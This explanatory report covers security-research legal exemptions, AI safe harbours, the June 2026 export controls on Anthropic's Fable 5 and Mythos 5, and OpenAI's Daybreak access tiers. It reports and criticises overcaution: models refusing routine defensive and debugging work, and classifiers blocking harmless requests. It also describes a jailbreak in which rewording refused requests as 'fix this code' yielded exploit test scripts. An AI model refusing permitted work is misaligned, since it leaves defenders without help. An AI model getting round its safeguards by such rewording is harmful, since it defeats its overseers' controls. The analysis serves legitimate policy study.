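Export law now explicitly protects incident response, but only for items that cross a border. A responder or researcher who takes a program apart or logs into someone else's machine can break other laws without sending anything abroad. In the United States, the two most important are copyright law's ban on breaking digital locks and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, the main federal law against hacking. Both cover actions that attackers and defenders share, and lawmakers and officials have spent years writing exemptions for defenders.

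### The ban on breaking digital locks

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998, prohibits bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Copyright covers software, so the ban applies to bypassing the encryption or password that protects the program inside a car or a voting machine. In theory, it could also apply to undoing the scrambling that hides malware, though a lawsuit from the malware's author is unlikely.

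Congress wrote an exemption for security testing into the same law. According to the text on govinfo, the US government's publishing site, testers may break a digital lock solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith. They need authorisation from the computer's owner or operator, and they must not break any other law, including the CFAA. A court also considers what they did with the results, such as whether they used them only to improve the owner's security or shared them directly with the system's developer. Digital Law Online, a legal reference site, quotes a congressional report that compares this to testing a door lock, which requires the owner's consent if the door belongs to someone else.

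Congress also let the Librarian of Congress grant temporary exemptions every three years, on the advice of the US Copyright Office. In 2015 the Librarian granted a broader exemption for good-faith security research. The security company Rapid7 reported in *New DMCA Exemption is a Positive Step for Security Researchers* (2015) that the exemption allowed researchers to break the locks on a device they had lawfully acquired. They no longer had to ask the company that made the software.

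The 2015 exemption covered only certain types of device, mainly consumer products, vehicles and implanted medical devices. Researchers had to work in a "controlled environment" and lost the exemption if they broke any other law. The computer scientists Felten and Halderman asked the Copyright Office to remove many of these conditions. They also objected to the word "solely", which required researchers to have no purpose besides good-faith research.

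In 2018, the Librarian removed the list of devices and added computers and networks that researchers test with the owner's or operator's authorisation. The Librarian also removed the word "controlled" to make it easier to test systems in live use. The environment still had to be safe, which Rapid7 (2018) said ruled out disabling a car on a highway. The 2018 wording, reproduced by FindLaw, kept the condition about other laws.

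In 2021 the Librarian replaced that condition with a warning. The current text, in the Federal Register (2024), says that researchers who qualify may still be liable under other laws and that the exemption is no defence against such liability. This was an improvement, because a researcher who broke an unrelated rule would previously have lost the copyright exemption too. The exemption still includes the word "solely".

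Guidance for researchers does not always reflect these changes. *Accepted Practices for Good-Faith Security Research* describes the exemption as covering devices that researchers own and hold, outside production environments. The exemption has been broader since 2018, and a company can now invite a researcher to test a system while customers are using it.

The exemption lapses unless the Librarian renews it. The current one lasts until October 2027, and supporters have petitioned to extend it, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions*. On 28 October 2026 the Office announced it intended to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, according to its page on the *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter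 article, lists security research among the exemptions on the fast track for renewal. If the Librarian agrees, the security research exemption will run until October 2030. Proposals for new exemptions take longer, with three rounds of comments between 7 December 2026 and 22 March 2027.

### The 2024 decision on AI research

In the previous round, researchers asked for a new exemption to study whether AI systems are trustworthy by testing generative models for biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing output. They argued that section 1201 discouraged this work because it banned them from bypassing the safeguards on AI platforms, including the systems that check users' accounts.

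The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency that advises on these exemptions, supported the request. It thought section 1201 would not apply to most of what the researchers described, but that certain prompts might count as breaking a digital lock. It also believed academics who said the law discouraged their work. Its version of the exemption would have dropped the requirement to own the device or have the operator's permission, which researchers studying a hosted model could rarely meet. Opponents replied that the wording was too broad, that researchers had not explained which locks they needed to break, and that an exemption would be premature.

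The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, recommended refusing the request, and the Librarian refused it. The main reason, according to the Federal Register, was that the harms researchers described came from "third-party control of online platforms", so an exemption from section 1201 would not have helped. A company can close a researcher's account whether or not the researcher has broken copyright law. Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office told IPWatchdog, in *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), that the decision was not a judgement on the policy behind the research, which was outside the scope of the law.

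The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* described the reasoning as somewhat reassuring, since it suggested that common ways of testing AI models do not violate section 1201. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) But an official's reading of the law protects researchers less than an exemption would. The center warned that researchers could still face liability for other techniques, such as breaking encryption for research unrelated to security, and under the CFAA.

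Both the Register and the Librarian thought Congress should consider AI research more generally. Gayed's incomplete list of new classes for the current round includes captioning, smart televisions, video games and repair, but not AI research.

### The 2022 policy on prosecuting researchers

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization" or to exceed authorized access, and it has no general exemption for research. But in May 2022, the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors to decline CFAA cases if the evidence shows that the defendant was doing, and meant to do, good-faith security research.

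The department borrowed most of its definition from the copyright exemption. Researchers must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith, and must do so in a way designed to avoid harm. They must use what they learn mainly to make that class of device, machine or online service safer, or to protect the people who use it. The department's addition of online services is important because the copyright definition mentions only devices and machines.

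The policy does not require the owner's permission. This is its biggest difference from the security-testing exemption in section 1201, and it matters because someone who finds a flaw in a public website often has not asked first. The main test is the researcher's purpose. Someone who looks for flaws to extort money from the owner is not acting in good faith, and the department said that claiming to do research was "not a free pass", according to ITPro's *Ethical hackers handed lifeline in controversial US cyber crime review*.

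Krebs on Security's *What Counts as “Good Faith Security Research?”* (2022) reports that legal experts still advised researchers to be careful. The policy is an instruction to prosecutors, so a defendant cannot rely on it in court, and a later administration could withdraw it. It also does not affect civil suits. The CFAA allows people who suffer certain kinds of loss to sue, and a system's owner may see an uninvited researcher as an intruder. State prosecutors do not have to follow the policy either, and every state has its own computer-crime law.

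The policy may also have changed less than it seemed to. Lisa Monaco, then the deputy attorney general, said the department had never been interested in prosecuting good-faith research. If she was right, the main benefit is that a nervous researcher or a company's lawyer can now point to a written definition of such research.

### Defences in other countries

Belgium and Portugal have gone further than the United States by writing protection into law. Belgium introduced its rules in February 2023 and revised them in 2024. People may look for flaws in a Belgian organisation's systems without its consent if they intend no harm, do no more than is necessary and proportionate, and report what they find. They must send a first report to the organisation and the national cybersecurity centre within 24 hours of discovering a possible flaw, and a full one within 72 hours. They may not publish the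 flaw without the centre's agreement.

Portugal changed its cybercrime law with a December 2025 decree that took effect in April 2026. The decree exempts people whose only aim is to find flaws and improve security by reporting them. They may earn their normal pay but not seek any other financial gain. The decree also forbids some methods, including phishing, stealing passwords, installing malware and overloading a service until it fails. Once a flaw is fixed, researchers have 10 days to delete any data they obtained.

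At the start of 2026, neither Germany nor the United Kingdom had a legal defence for security researchers. In November 2024, Germany's justice ministry published a draft law that would have protected people who access a system to find a flaw and intend to report it, provided the access was necessary. The governing coalition collapsed the same month and the draft went no further. The coalition that took office in 2025 promised to give security researchers legal certainty. In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access a crime whatever the motive. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, said in December 2025 that the government was considering a defence for researchers who find and report flaws.

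A legal defence is more dependable than a charging policy because a defendant can use it in court. But the texts and proposals in all four countries are written for people who find a flaw and report it. Incident responders usually start work after someone has already used the flaw, and they want to know what the attacker did and took.

### Safe harbours for AI research

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who follow certain rules. Software companies have long offered this protection to outsiders who report flaws. In March 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed extending it to people who test AI systems in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, and more than 300 people signed an open letter in support.

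The proposal combined a legal safe harbour with a technical one. Under the legal safe harbour, AI companies would promise not to sue people for good-faith safety research. Under the technical one, they would also protect researchers from losing their accounts, since a test for dangerous behaviour can look exactly like misuse. A company could let universities or other trusted bodies vouch for researchers in advance, or give suspended researchers a fair way to appeal. The technical safe harbour addresses the platform's control over access, a problem the Copyright Office identified seven months later.

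HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting flaws, published a standard pledge for AI research in January 2026. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing of their AI systems as authorised, not to take legal action over it, and to waive terms of service that would forbid it. The pledge binds only the company that makes it, so if a test also touches another company's system, that company can still sue.

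These promises protect researchers who study AI systems, but not responders who use AI to investigate an intrusion. Someone testing whether Claude will write ransomware might be covered, but a responder asking Claude to explain ransomware found on a hospital's server is an ordinary customer. Providers could help responders by extending the technical safe harbour to them, because submitting malware all night can also get an account suspended.

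### Four tests and a hijacked server

The exemptions depend on who the person is, what they did, why they did it and whose permission they had. Most combine several of these tests. An exemption in section 1201 for encryption research, for example, depends on whether researchers have suitable training or employment, whether they tried to get permission and how they shared their findings. In routine work, the four tests usually give the same result. A responder who decodes malware on their employer's computer is a professional, does no harm, has a good purpose and has permission.

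They can disagree when the evidence is on someone else's machine. Suppose an intruder steals patient records from a hospital and stores them on a server belonging to a small web-design firm. The firm doesn't know that the intruder has taken over its server. A responder working for the hospital finds the server's address and password inside the malware. It is Saturday night and nobody at the firm answers the phone. The responder logs in, lists the files, and copies the stolen records and the intruder's tools without changing anything.

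| Test | Example in US law | Does the responder pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Section 1201 exempts authorised security work by government staff and contractors | Not as a private employee, although professional training would count in some exemptions |
| Conduct | The 2022 policy requires care to avoid harm | Probably, because the responder only read and copied files |
| Purpose | The copyright exemption and the 2022 policy require good-faith work on a security flaw | Unclear |
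| Permission | Section 1201's security-testing exemption requires the owner's or operator's authorisation | No |

It is unclear whether the responder meets the purpose test, despite a good motive. The 2022 policy protects work on a security flaw, while the responder is mainly investigating a theft. Under the policy, the results should also make the type of machine accessed safer or protect its users, but here they mainly protect the hospital and its patients. The responder could answer that the intruder's tools may reveal the flaw that let the intruder in, and that the firm also benefits from learning about the hijacking. A federal prosecutor might well accept this and decline the case, but the firm could still try to sue, and a state prosecutor could disagree.

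Under the permission test, the hospital cannot authorise the login, because it owns the records but not the server. Having the intruder's password does not give the responder the right to use it. If the firm's owner calls back and agrees, the problem largely disappears, even if the responder then types the same commands. Something close to this happened in the OALABS case, where the owner of the hijacked server downloaded the intruder's files. Hugging Face's responders were in a similar situation when they retrieved logs from a Modal customer's application that the agents had taken over.

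European law would not clearly help the responder. Belgium's rules protect a search for flaws followed by a report, and Portugal's apply only if the sole aim is to find and report flaws. In Britain, the lack of permission would probably decide the case against the responder. The safest course is to preserve the malware, keep trying to reach the firm and its hosting company, and ask the police to obtain the files, but the intruder could move or sell the records in the meantime.

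The case would be even harder for an AI provider. If the provider had already verified the hospital's security team, it would know who was asking, but that would satisfy only the status test. Permission depends on the particular server and can change with one phone call. A model asked to log in and copy the files might reasonably refuse, and this would not be a false refusal under the definition used here, because nobody with authority over the server had agreed. It would be a false refusal if the model declined to decode the malware on the hospital's own computer for the same responder. An access scheme that checks only people cannot distinguish between these requests, and a written claim of permission would not be enough, because an attacker can invent one.

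### No duty to help

All these exemptions remove a penalty, but none requires a company to provide help. Under the copyright exemption, the ban "shall not apply" to certain people, and the 2022 policy sets out when prosecutors should not bring charges. An AI provider can comply with both and still refuse every request about malware.

Hugging Face's responders did not need a legal exemption to read their own company's logs, but Claude still refused much of the work. A broader research defence would not have changed that. The Copyright Office rejected the AI research exemption because making a user's conduct lawful does not restore access when a platform controls it, and the same reasoning applies here.

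An exemption may not protect a provider that wants to help. The Librarian's temporary exemptions cover people who break a lock, but section 1201 separately bans supplying tools for breaking locks. The Librarian cannot waive that ban. The narrower exemption for security testing does allow people to make and distribute tools for authorised tests, but it is unclear whether a lock-breaking program written by a model would count as a tool supplied by the provider. A cautious provider could therefore refuse even if it believed the researcher's own work was lawful.

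The laws could still influence refusals indirectly, because they give providers a tested definition of good-faith research and reduce the fear that an honest customer's work is criminal. Legislators could also require providers to offer verified responders a quick appeal or to explain a refusal. None of the exemptions described here imposes either requirement, so a blocked responder has to rely on the provider's terms and any access scheme it runs.

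## The June 2026 export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, defenders lost access to two AI models because of a government order rather than a provider's filter. The US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic shut down both models for everyone, and Fable 5 did not return for almost three weeks. It came back with an extra safeguard that also blocked ordinary programming work more often.

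### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work.

On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told government officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down. Anthropic received a formal letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m.,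 according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

The order applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. Americans could legally have kept using the models, but Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night after realising that the models would have to go offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

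### The "is-informed" letter

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a single company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department uses such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but had never issued one this broad. Unlike the 2015 proposal on intrusion software, this order had no public comment period and took effect the day it arrived.

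The letter relied on two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Because the second power applies only to particular countries, it is an odd basis for an order that also covered a British hospital or a Canadian bank.

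It is also doubtful that using a hosted model counts as an export. The customer receives answers to prompts, but not the model's parameters or source code. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009 to 2014, that remote use of software is not an export unless technology or source code is transferred. The government could argue that a customer can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that the rules on sharing technology with foreigners inside the United States exclude compiled programs, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct source code from them. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers.

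Published descriptions of the letter mention no exception for incident response like the one in the department's 2022 rule. A responder could still send an intruder's control program to a foreign colleague in London without a licence, but could not have let that colleague ask Fable what the program did.

### "Fix this code"

Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, who had helped renegotiate the Wassenaar controls. According to her paper for the company, *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers collected open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues, but it complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then turned its output into scripts for testing the fixes through several manual steps.

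Anthropic added that in one case Fable produced code that showed how to exploit a flaw. The code may be one of the test scripts that Moussouris describes, since a script that tests a fix by attempting the attack is also a basic exploit against an unfixed system.

Moussouris argued that removing the behaviour would make the model worse at repairing software. Amazon had found a real way around the safeguard, since the changed wording got Fable to do work it had just refused, but the safeguard had been blocking a task that defenders do every day.

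Anthropic then tested whether weaker models could do the same. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws Fable had found. All eight models Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but outsiders could easily check it with the same code. Moussouris also thought other capable models would respond the same way.

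### The government's case

Officials worried about what else a bypass might unlock. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using the same abilities, and Amazon's researchers had bypassed one of those safeguards within three days.

The White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the problem. The agency concluded that Fable's guardrails could be stripped away, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable 5* (2026). The case for withdrawing Fable was strong if the NSA could remove them in general, but weak if it only confirmed Amazon's method. The reports give no details of what the agency got the model to do.

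The experts who opposed the order argued that other models could do everything in Amazon's report. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not reach the standard set by Mythos. Both claims can be true, because the experts were comparing what Amazon had demonstrated, while the official was comparing what the models could do without safeguards. The two sides disagreed about how likely a small bypass was to lead to a large one. Anthropic said thousands of hours of testing before release had found no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, though it expected someone to find one eventually.

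Officials also accused Anthropic of not taking the warning seriously. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. New Kerala (2026) reported that Sacks found it hard to understand how a company that had called Mythos a cyberweapon could dismiss a bypass as not serious. A senior official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of "begging" the company to cooperate, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. Anthropic had told the government about the release several times beforehand, and a source close to the company said officials had not objected.

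Concern about Chinese access may explain why the order included Mythos 5. The bypass does not explain it, because Mythos 5 already had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reports that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. This would fit the letter's reference to foreign military intelligence, described in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Reuters, 2026). Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access in their talks about the bypass and the controls.

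On the published evidence, Amazon's report alone does not justify withdrawing Fable 5 from every user. The decision on Mythos 5 is harder to judge because the evidence of Chinese access is not public.

### The open letter

On Sunday 14 June, a group of security professionals wrote to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, asking them to lift the order. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, led the effort. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) names other signatories, including Moussouris, the computer scientist Paul Vixie, Sophos chief executive Joe Levy and Nvidia security researcher Aaron Grattafiori.

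News reports gave different numbers of signatories because people kept signing. Axios counted over 40 names on Sunday evening, and Reuters counted more than 80 on Monday. By Tuesday the total had passed 100, according to AP's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions on Anthropic* (2026). Most of the signatories had not read Amazon's report, and Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had.

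The signatories applied the asymmetry argument to an export control. They wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it. Attackers could still use other American models and Chinese ones, while defenders needed the most capable tools to fix flaws before anyone exploited them. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reports that they also argued Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

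This version of the argument undercuts itself in the same way as the general one. If GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 are about as useful for security work as Fable, losing Fable does defenders little harm. The signatories also joked about how often Fable's safeguards had blocked basic defensive work on its first day. They make a convincing case that the order did little to stop attackers, but their case that it greatly harmed defenders is weaker, at least for Fable.

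The argument is stronger for Mythos 5. Stamos told Axios that only the Mythos models could turn a proof of concept into a fully autonomous attack. He also said that nobody could give Fable the whole Linux kernel and ask for every security flaw. A team with Mythos 5 therefore lost abilities it could not get from ordinary hosted models. But Anthropic had given only a few selected teams access to it.

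### What defenders lost

No published account names a responder who lost either model during a live incident, and none reports an intrusion that lasted longer or did more damage because of the shutdown. Some responders may well have lost a tool mid-task, since Fable became unavailable worldwide on a Friday night, but they had had at most three days to start depending on it.

Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, remained available, as did OpenAI's models and open-weight ones. Fable's safeguards often sent the cybersecurity requests they blocked to Opus 4.8 anyway, so many users would have noticed little change for that kind of work. They would have missed Fable more for tasks its filters usually allowed, such as searching logs, which it rarely refused in later tests by Kassianik and colleagues.

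Some defenders, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, still had Mythos Preview, an earlier version of Mythos that Anthropic had given to roughly 200 organisations, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*. Anthropic had also invited the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to join Glasswing, but withdrew the offer after the order. ENISA is the clearest named example of a defender that lost out, though it lost promised access rather than a tool it was already using.

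The open letter is mainly about finding and fixing flaws before attackers use them. A break of nearly three weeks could have delayed some fixes and given attackers time to exploit the unfixed flaws. Nobody has published an estimate of how many flaws may have been affected.

### The trusted-partner list

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex to a second letter. The annex listed more than 100, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could also use the model. The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

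This was a verified access scheme in which the government decided who could use the models. It solved the nationality problem by approving whole organisations, so a listed company did not have to exclude foreign members of its security team. But Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes wording that covers only the listed organisations and their employees. An outside firm that a listed hospital hired during an intrusion would apparently have needed to be on the list itself. Lutnick could also change the list at any time, so a team could not be sure that it would still have the model when an incident began.

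On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, after telling the government who the partners were. For a few days, the newest models from both companies were available only to selected organisations. Any other company that discovered an intrusion that week had to use an older hosted model or an open-weight one.

### The price of the return

The government withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic had sent engineers to Washington, and a US official quoted by Axios said the company wanted to show that it had already solved the problem. The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models, said the first changes were not good enough, and Anthropic made more. It later reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the safeguards from before and after the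 changes and found both sets extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic's main change was to train a new safeguard classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. Fable then shows the user a notice of the block and passes the request to Opus 4.8.

The 99% figure measures how well the classifier stops one known technique, not how many legitimate requests it blocks or whether an attacker could succeed with different wording. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not give a rate. Some increase was hard to avoid because the technique began with a request to fix code, which is a common request from programmers.

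Fable's safeguards had been strict from the start. Anthropic blocks some probably harmless requests as a safety margin, so that someone who finds a small gap in the filter is more likely to reach a harmless task than a dangerous one. It made this margin much larger for Fable than for any earlier model, and considered Amazon's bypass an example of the margin working. If it was, the new classifier restored a block on work that Anthropic itself regarded as routine defence.

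Anthropic also proposed rating future jailbreaks on four criteria: how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to discover. Amazon's method would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could match it, but high on the last because "fix this code" is an obvious request. A scale like this could have given the two sides something more specific to argue about on 12 June. However, Anthropic designed it after the dispute, and the first criterion is the one on which Anthropic's case was strongest.

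The company set up a team to watch for jailbreak reports at all hours. It announced no similar service for defenders whose legitimate work the new classifier blocked.

### Did refusals of defenders rise in July?

In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris wrote that the relaunch had confirmed the earlier warning, because debugging is part of a defender's daily work. She cited Anthropic's admission about coding requests as evidence. The article includes no measurements and names no defender who encountered more refusals.

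The best before-and-after comparison is *Fable 5 is back* by Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train and test AI models. It reports Fable's scores on the same software engineering benchmark before the shutdown and after the return. Fable's score for debugging from telemetry, the records that running software produces, fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. Its score for connecting different pieces of software fell only from 61.33% to 59.33%. Mercor attributed the loss to the added safeguards, which sent blocked prompts to Opus 4.8.

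Reading telemetry to find out what went wrong is similar to part of a responder's job, so the result makes it plausible that responders also received more help from the weaker model. But Mercor tested ordinary software faults, not intrusions. The new classifier may have affected security requests much less, because Fable's original safeguards already blocked many of them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that even before the shutdown, several independent testers could not fully evaluate Fable because it refused some prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8.

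There is no good reason to blame the export controls for the refusals at Hugging Face that month. Fable's June safeguards were also designed to catch exploit code and attack commands, so the responders might well have met the same refusals without the new classifier. Opus refused some of their requests too, and Anthropic described the classifier only as a change to Fable.

Fable seems to have become less useful for debugging in July, but nobody has shown that it refused security responders more often than in June. To find out, someone would need to compare its answers to the same incident-response requests before and after the shutdown. Anthropic could look for similar requests in its records from both periods, although the period before the shutdown lasted only three days.

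Anthropic relaxed its safeguards in an update at the start of September. Some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). This suggests that many of the summer's interventions were avoidable, but the figure does not separate the effect of the July classifier from that of Fable's strict launch settings.

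## OpenAI's Daybreak scheme and the OpenCode attack

In June 2026 the US government decided which organisations could use Mythos 5. OpenAI had been making similar decisions about its own models since February through Trusted Access for Cyber, a verified access scheme that now has two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. In October, the team behind the coding tool OpenCode ran into AI refusals while attackers were still trying to break in, and OpenAI gave it Daybreak Blue during the incident. The case is one of the few that can show whether such a scheme helps a team that did not have access when the attack began.

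### From an identity check to two tiers

OpenAI announced the scheme in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) on 5 February, the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this was the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity on its scale of dangerous abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could automate a whole cyberattack, but added stronger safeguards, including trusted access, as a precaution. The company also offered developers $10 million in credits for defensive work with its models.

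Willison's *14th April 2026* (2026) describes how individuals could join by sending a photo of a government identity document, which the company Persona processed. In April 2026, OpenAI began expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its general model that was less likely to refuse legitimate security work. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, the new model could take apart compiled programs, which helps a responder who has a malware sample but not its source code. Applicants had to fill in a separate form to get it. US government agencies did not have it at the time, according to SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program*.

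GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on 7 May as a limited preview, which OpenAI announced in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). According to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch*, OpenAI still blocked verified users from stealing credentials, deploying malware, establishing persistence, evading detection, and exploiting other people's systems without permission. OpenAI has not published figures on how well its filters distinguish setting up persistence from removing it.

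In June, OpenAI described the middle level of access as suitable for malware analysis, detection rules and checking patches, but did not mention incident response. It added incident response in August, when it replaced the earlier levels with Blue and Red. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported that many defenders had faced high refusal rates from the leading companies' models. By early September, 2,000 organisations and workspaces had approval.

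### What Blue and Red allow

The table gives the position in late November 2026, according to OpenAI's help page.

| | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Adults and organisations | Organisations only |
| General models with fewer refusals | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | All the Blue models, plus GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol |
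| Specialist security models | None | GPT-5.6-Cyber, and GPT-6 Cyber with further approval |
| Main uses | Incident response, malware analysis, detection rules, sorting vulnerabilities, code review, checking patches | Authorised break-in tests, writing and checking exploits, vulnerability research |

In August, OpenAI wrote that Blue removed the system-level safeguards that screen security requests. But on a later help page, it promised only "reduced refusals" and warned that most existing safeguards still apply to Blue and some can apply even to Red. So a team with Blue should still expect some blocks.

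Blue does not reduce refusals on OpenAI's newest models. A responder must choose between the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, with standard safeguards and GPT-6 Sol with fewer refusals. OpenAI is probably being cautious about Astra's abilities, since Axios reported in August that the company had delayed the model after it reached critical hacking abilities in tests. OpenAI says it is working to give Blue customers reduced refusals on Astra.

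Checking a patch can also involve work from both tiers. OpenAI lists patch validation under Blue but puts writing a proof-of-concept exploit under Red. A responder who needs a working exploit to test a patch may therefore need Red access, which self-employed responders cannot apply for.

### Checks, waiting and switching it on

An individual applicant needs a paid plan and must first secure the account by registering at least two sign-in methods. One must be a physical security key, a small device that proves the user is present. Turning on the extra protection signs the user out of every device and disables passwords and ordinary email recovery. OpenAI checks the applicant's identity only after this is done. The applicant then selects the key to use for Daybreak and waits for a result.

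These precautions guard against account theft, but they work better for someone preparing for an incident than for someone already responding to one. A responder who discovers an intrusion on Saturday night and doesn't own a security key has to buy one before the identity check can start.

Organisations follow a separate process. OpenAI may ask what security work they do, how they want to use the models, which account they will use and for evidence that they can be trusted. It considers the risk, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen security more widely, which gives prominent companies an advantage over obscure ones. Red requires stronger checks and a separate approval.

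Neither passing OpenAI's identity check nor having a commercial contract guarantees approval. OpenAI also does not say how long approval takes for either tier, while Anthropic at least has a two-day target for decisions on defensive work.

OpenAI leaves Daybreak off by default, even for approved teams. An administrator has to enable it for particular staff or projects. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user then has to turn it on as well. Software that connects directly to the newer models has to specify Daybreak in each request, or OpenAI applies standard refusals. An approved team that never tests these settings could still meet refusals during an attack. OpenAI tells users who think it has wrongly blocked defensive work to send its support staff the exact message, the time and a short description of the task, but does not promise a reply time.

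OpenAI says it monitors Daybreak users and requires them to attest that their work is lawful and authorised, but gives few details of the monitoring. Approval does not include "Zero Data Retention", a separate arrangement that limits what OpenAI keeps. A responder who submits an intruder's logs should therefore assume that OpenAI may store them, including any working passwords in them.

OpenAI also urges Daybreak customers to let Codex review risky actions before carrying them out. The review can block steps that look destructive. This is a reasonable precaution, given that agents with reduced safeguards broke into Hugging Face, but a responder's agent may have good reason to delete files or disable accounts.

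### OpenAI's refusal benchmark

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (August 2026) tested how much the tiers reduce refusals. The company wrote requests about advanced security work, such as getting around a login check, gaining administrator rights and combining several flaws into one exploit. It measured how often each model completed them at its highest publicly available reasoning setting.

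| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue made almost no difference. If it removed the outer filters, as OpenAI said, the model itself was still declining about 98% of these requests because of its training. Saebo and colleagues found that filters accounted for nearly all the refusals they recorded. The two results are compatible, because when a filter stops a request first, the test doesn't show how the model would have responded. OpenAI had to train a different model to raise the share of requests accepted from about 2% to 95%.

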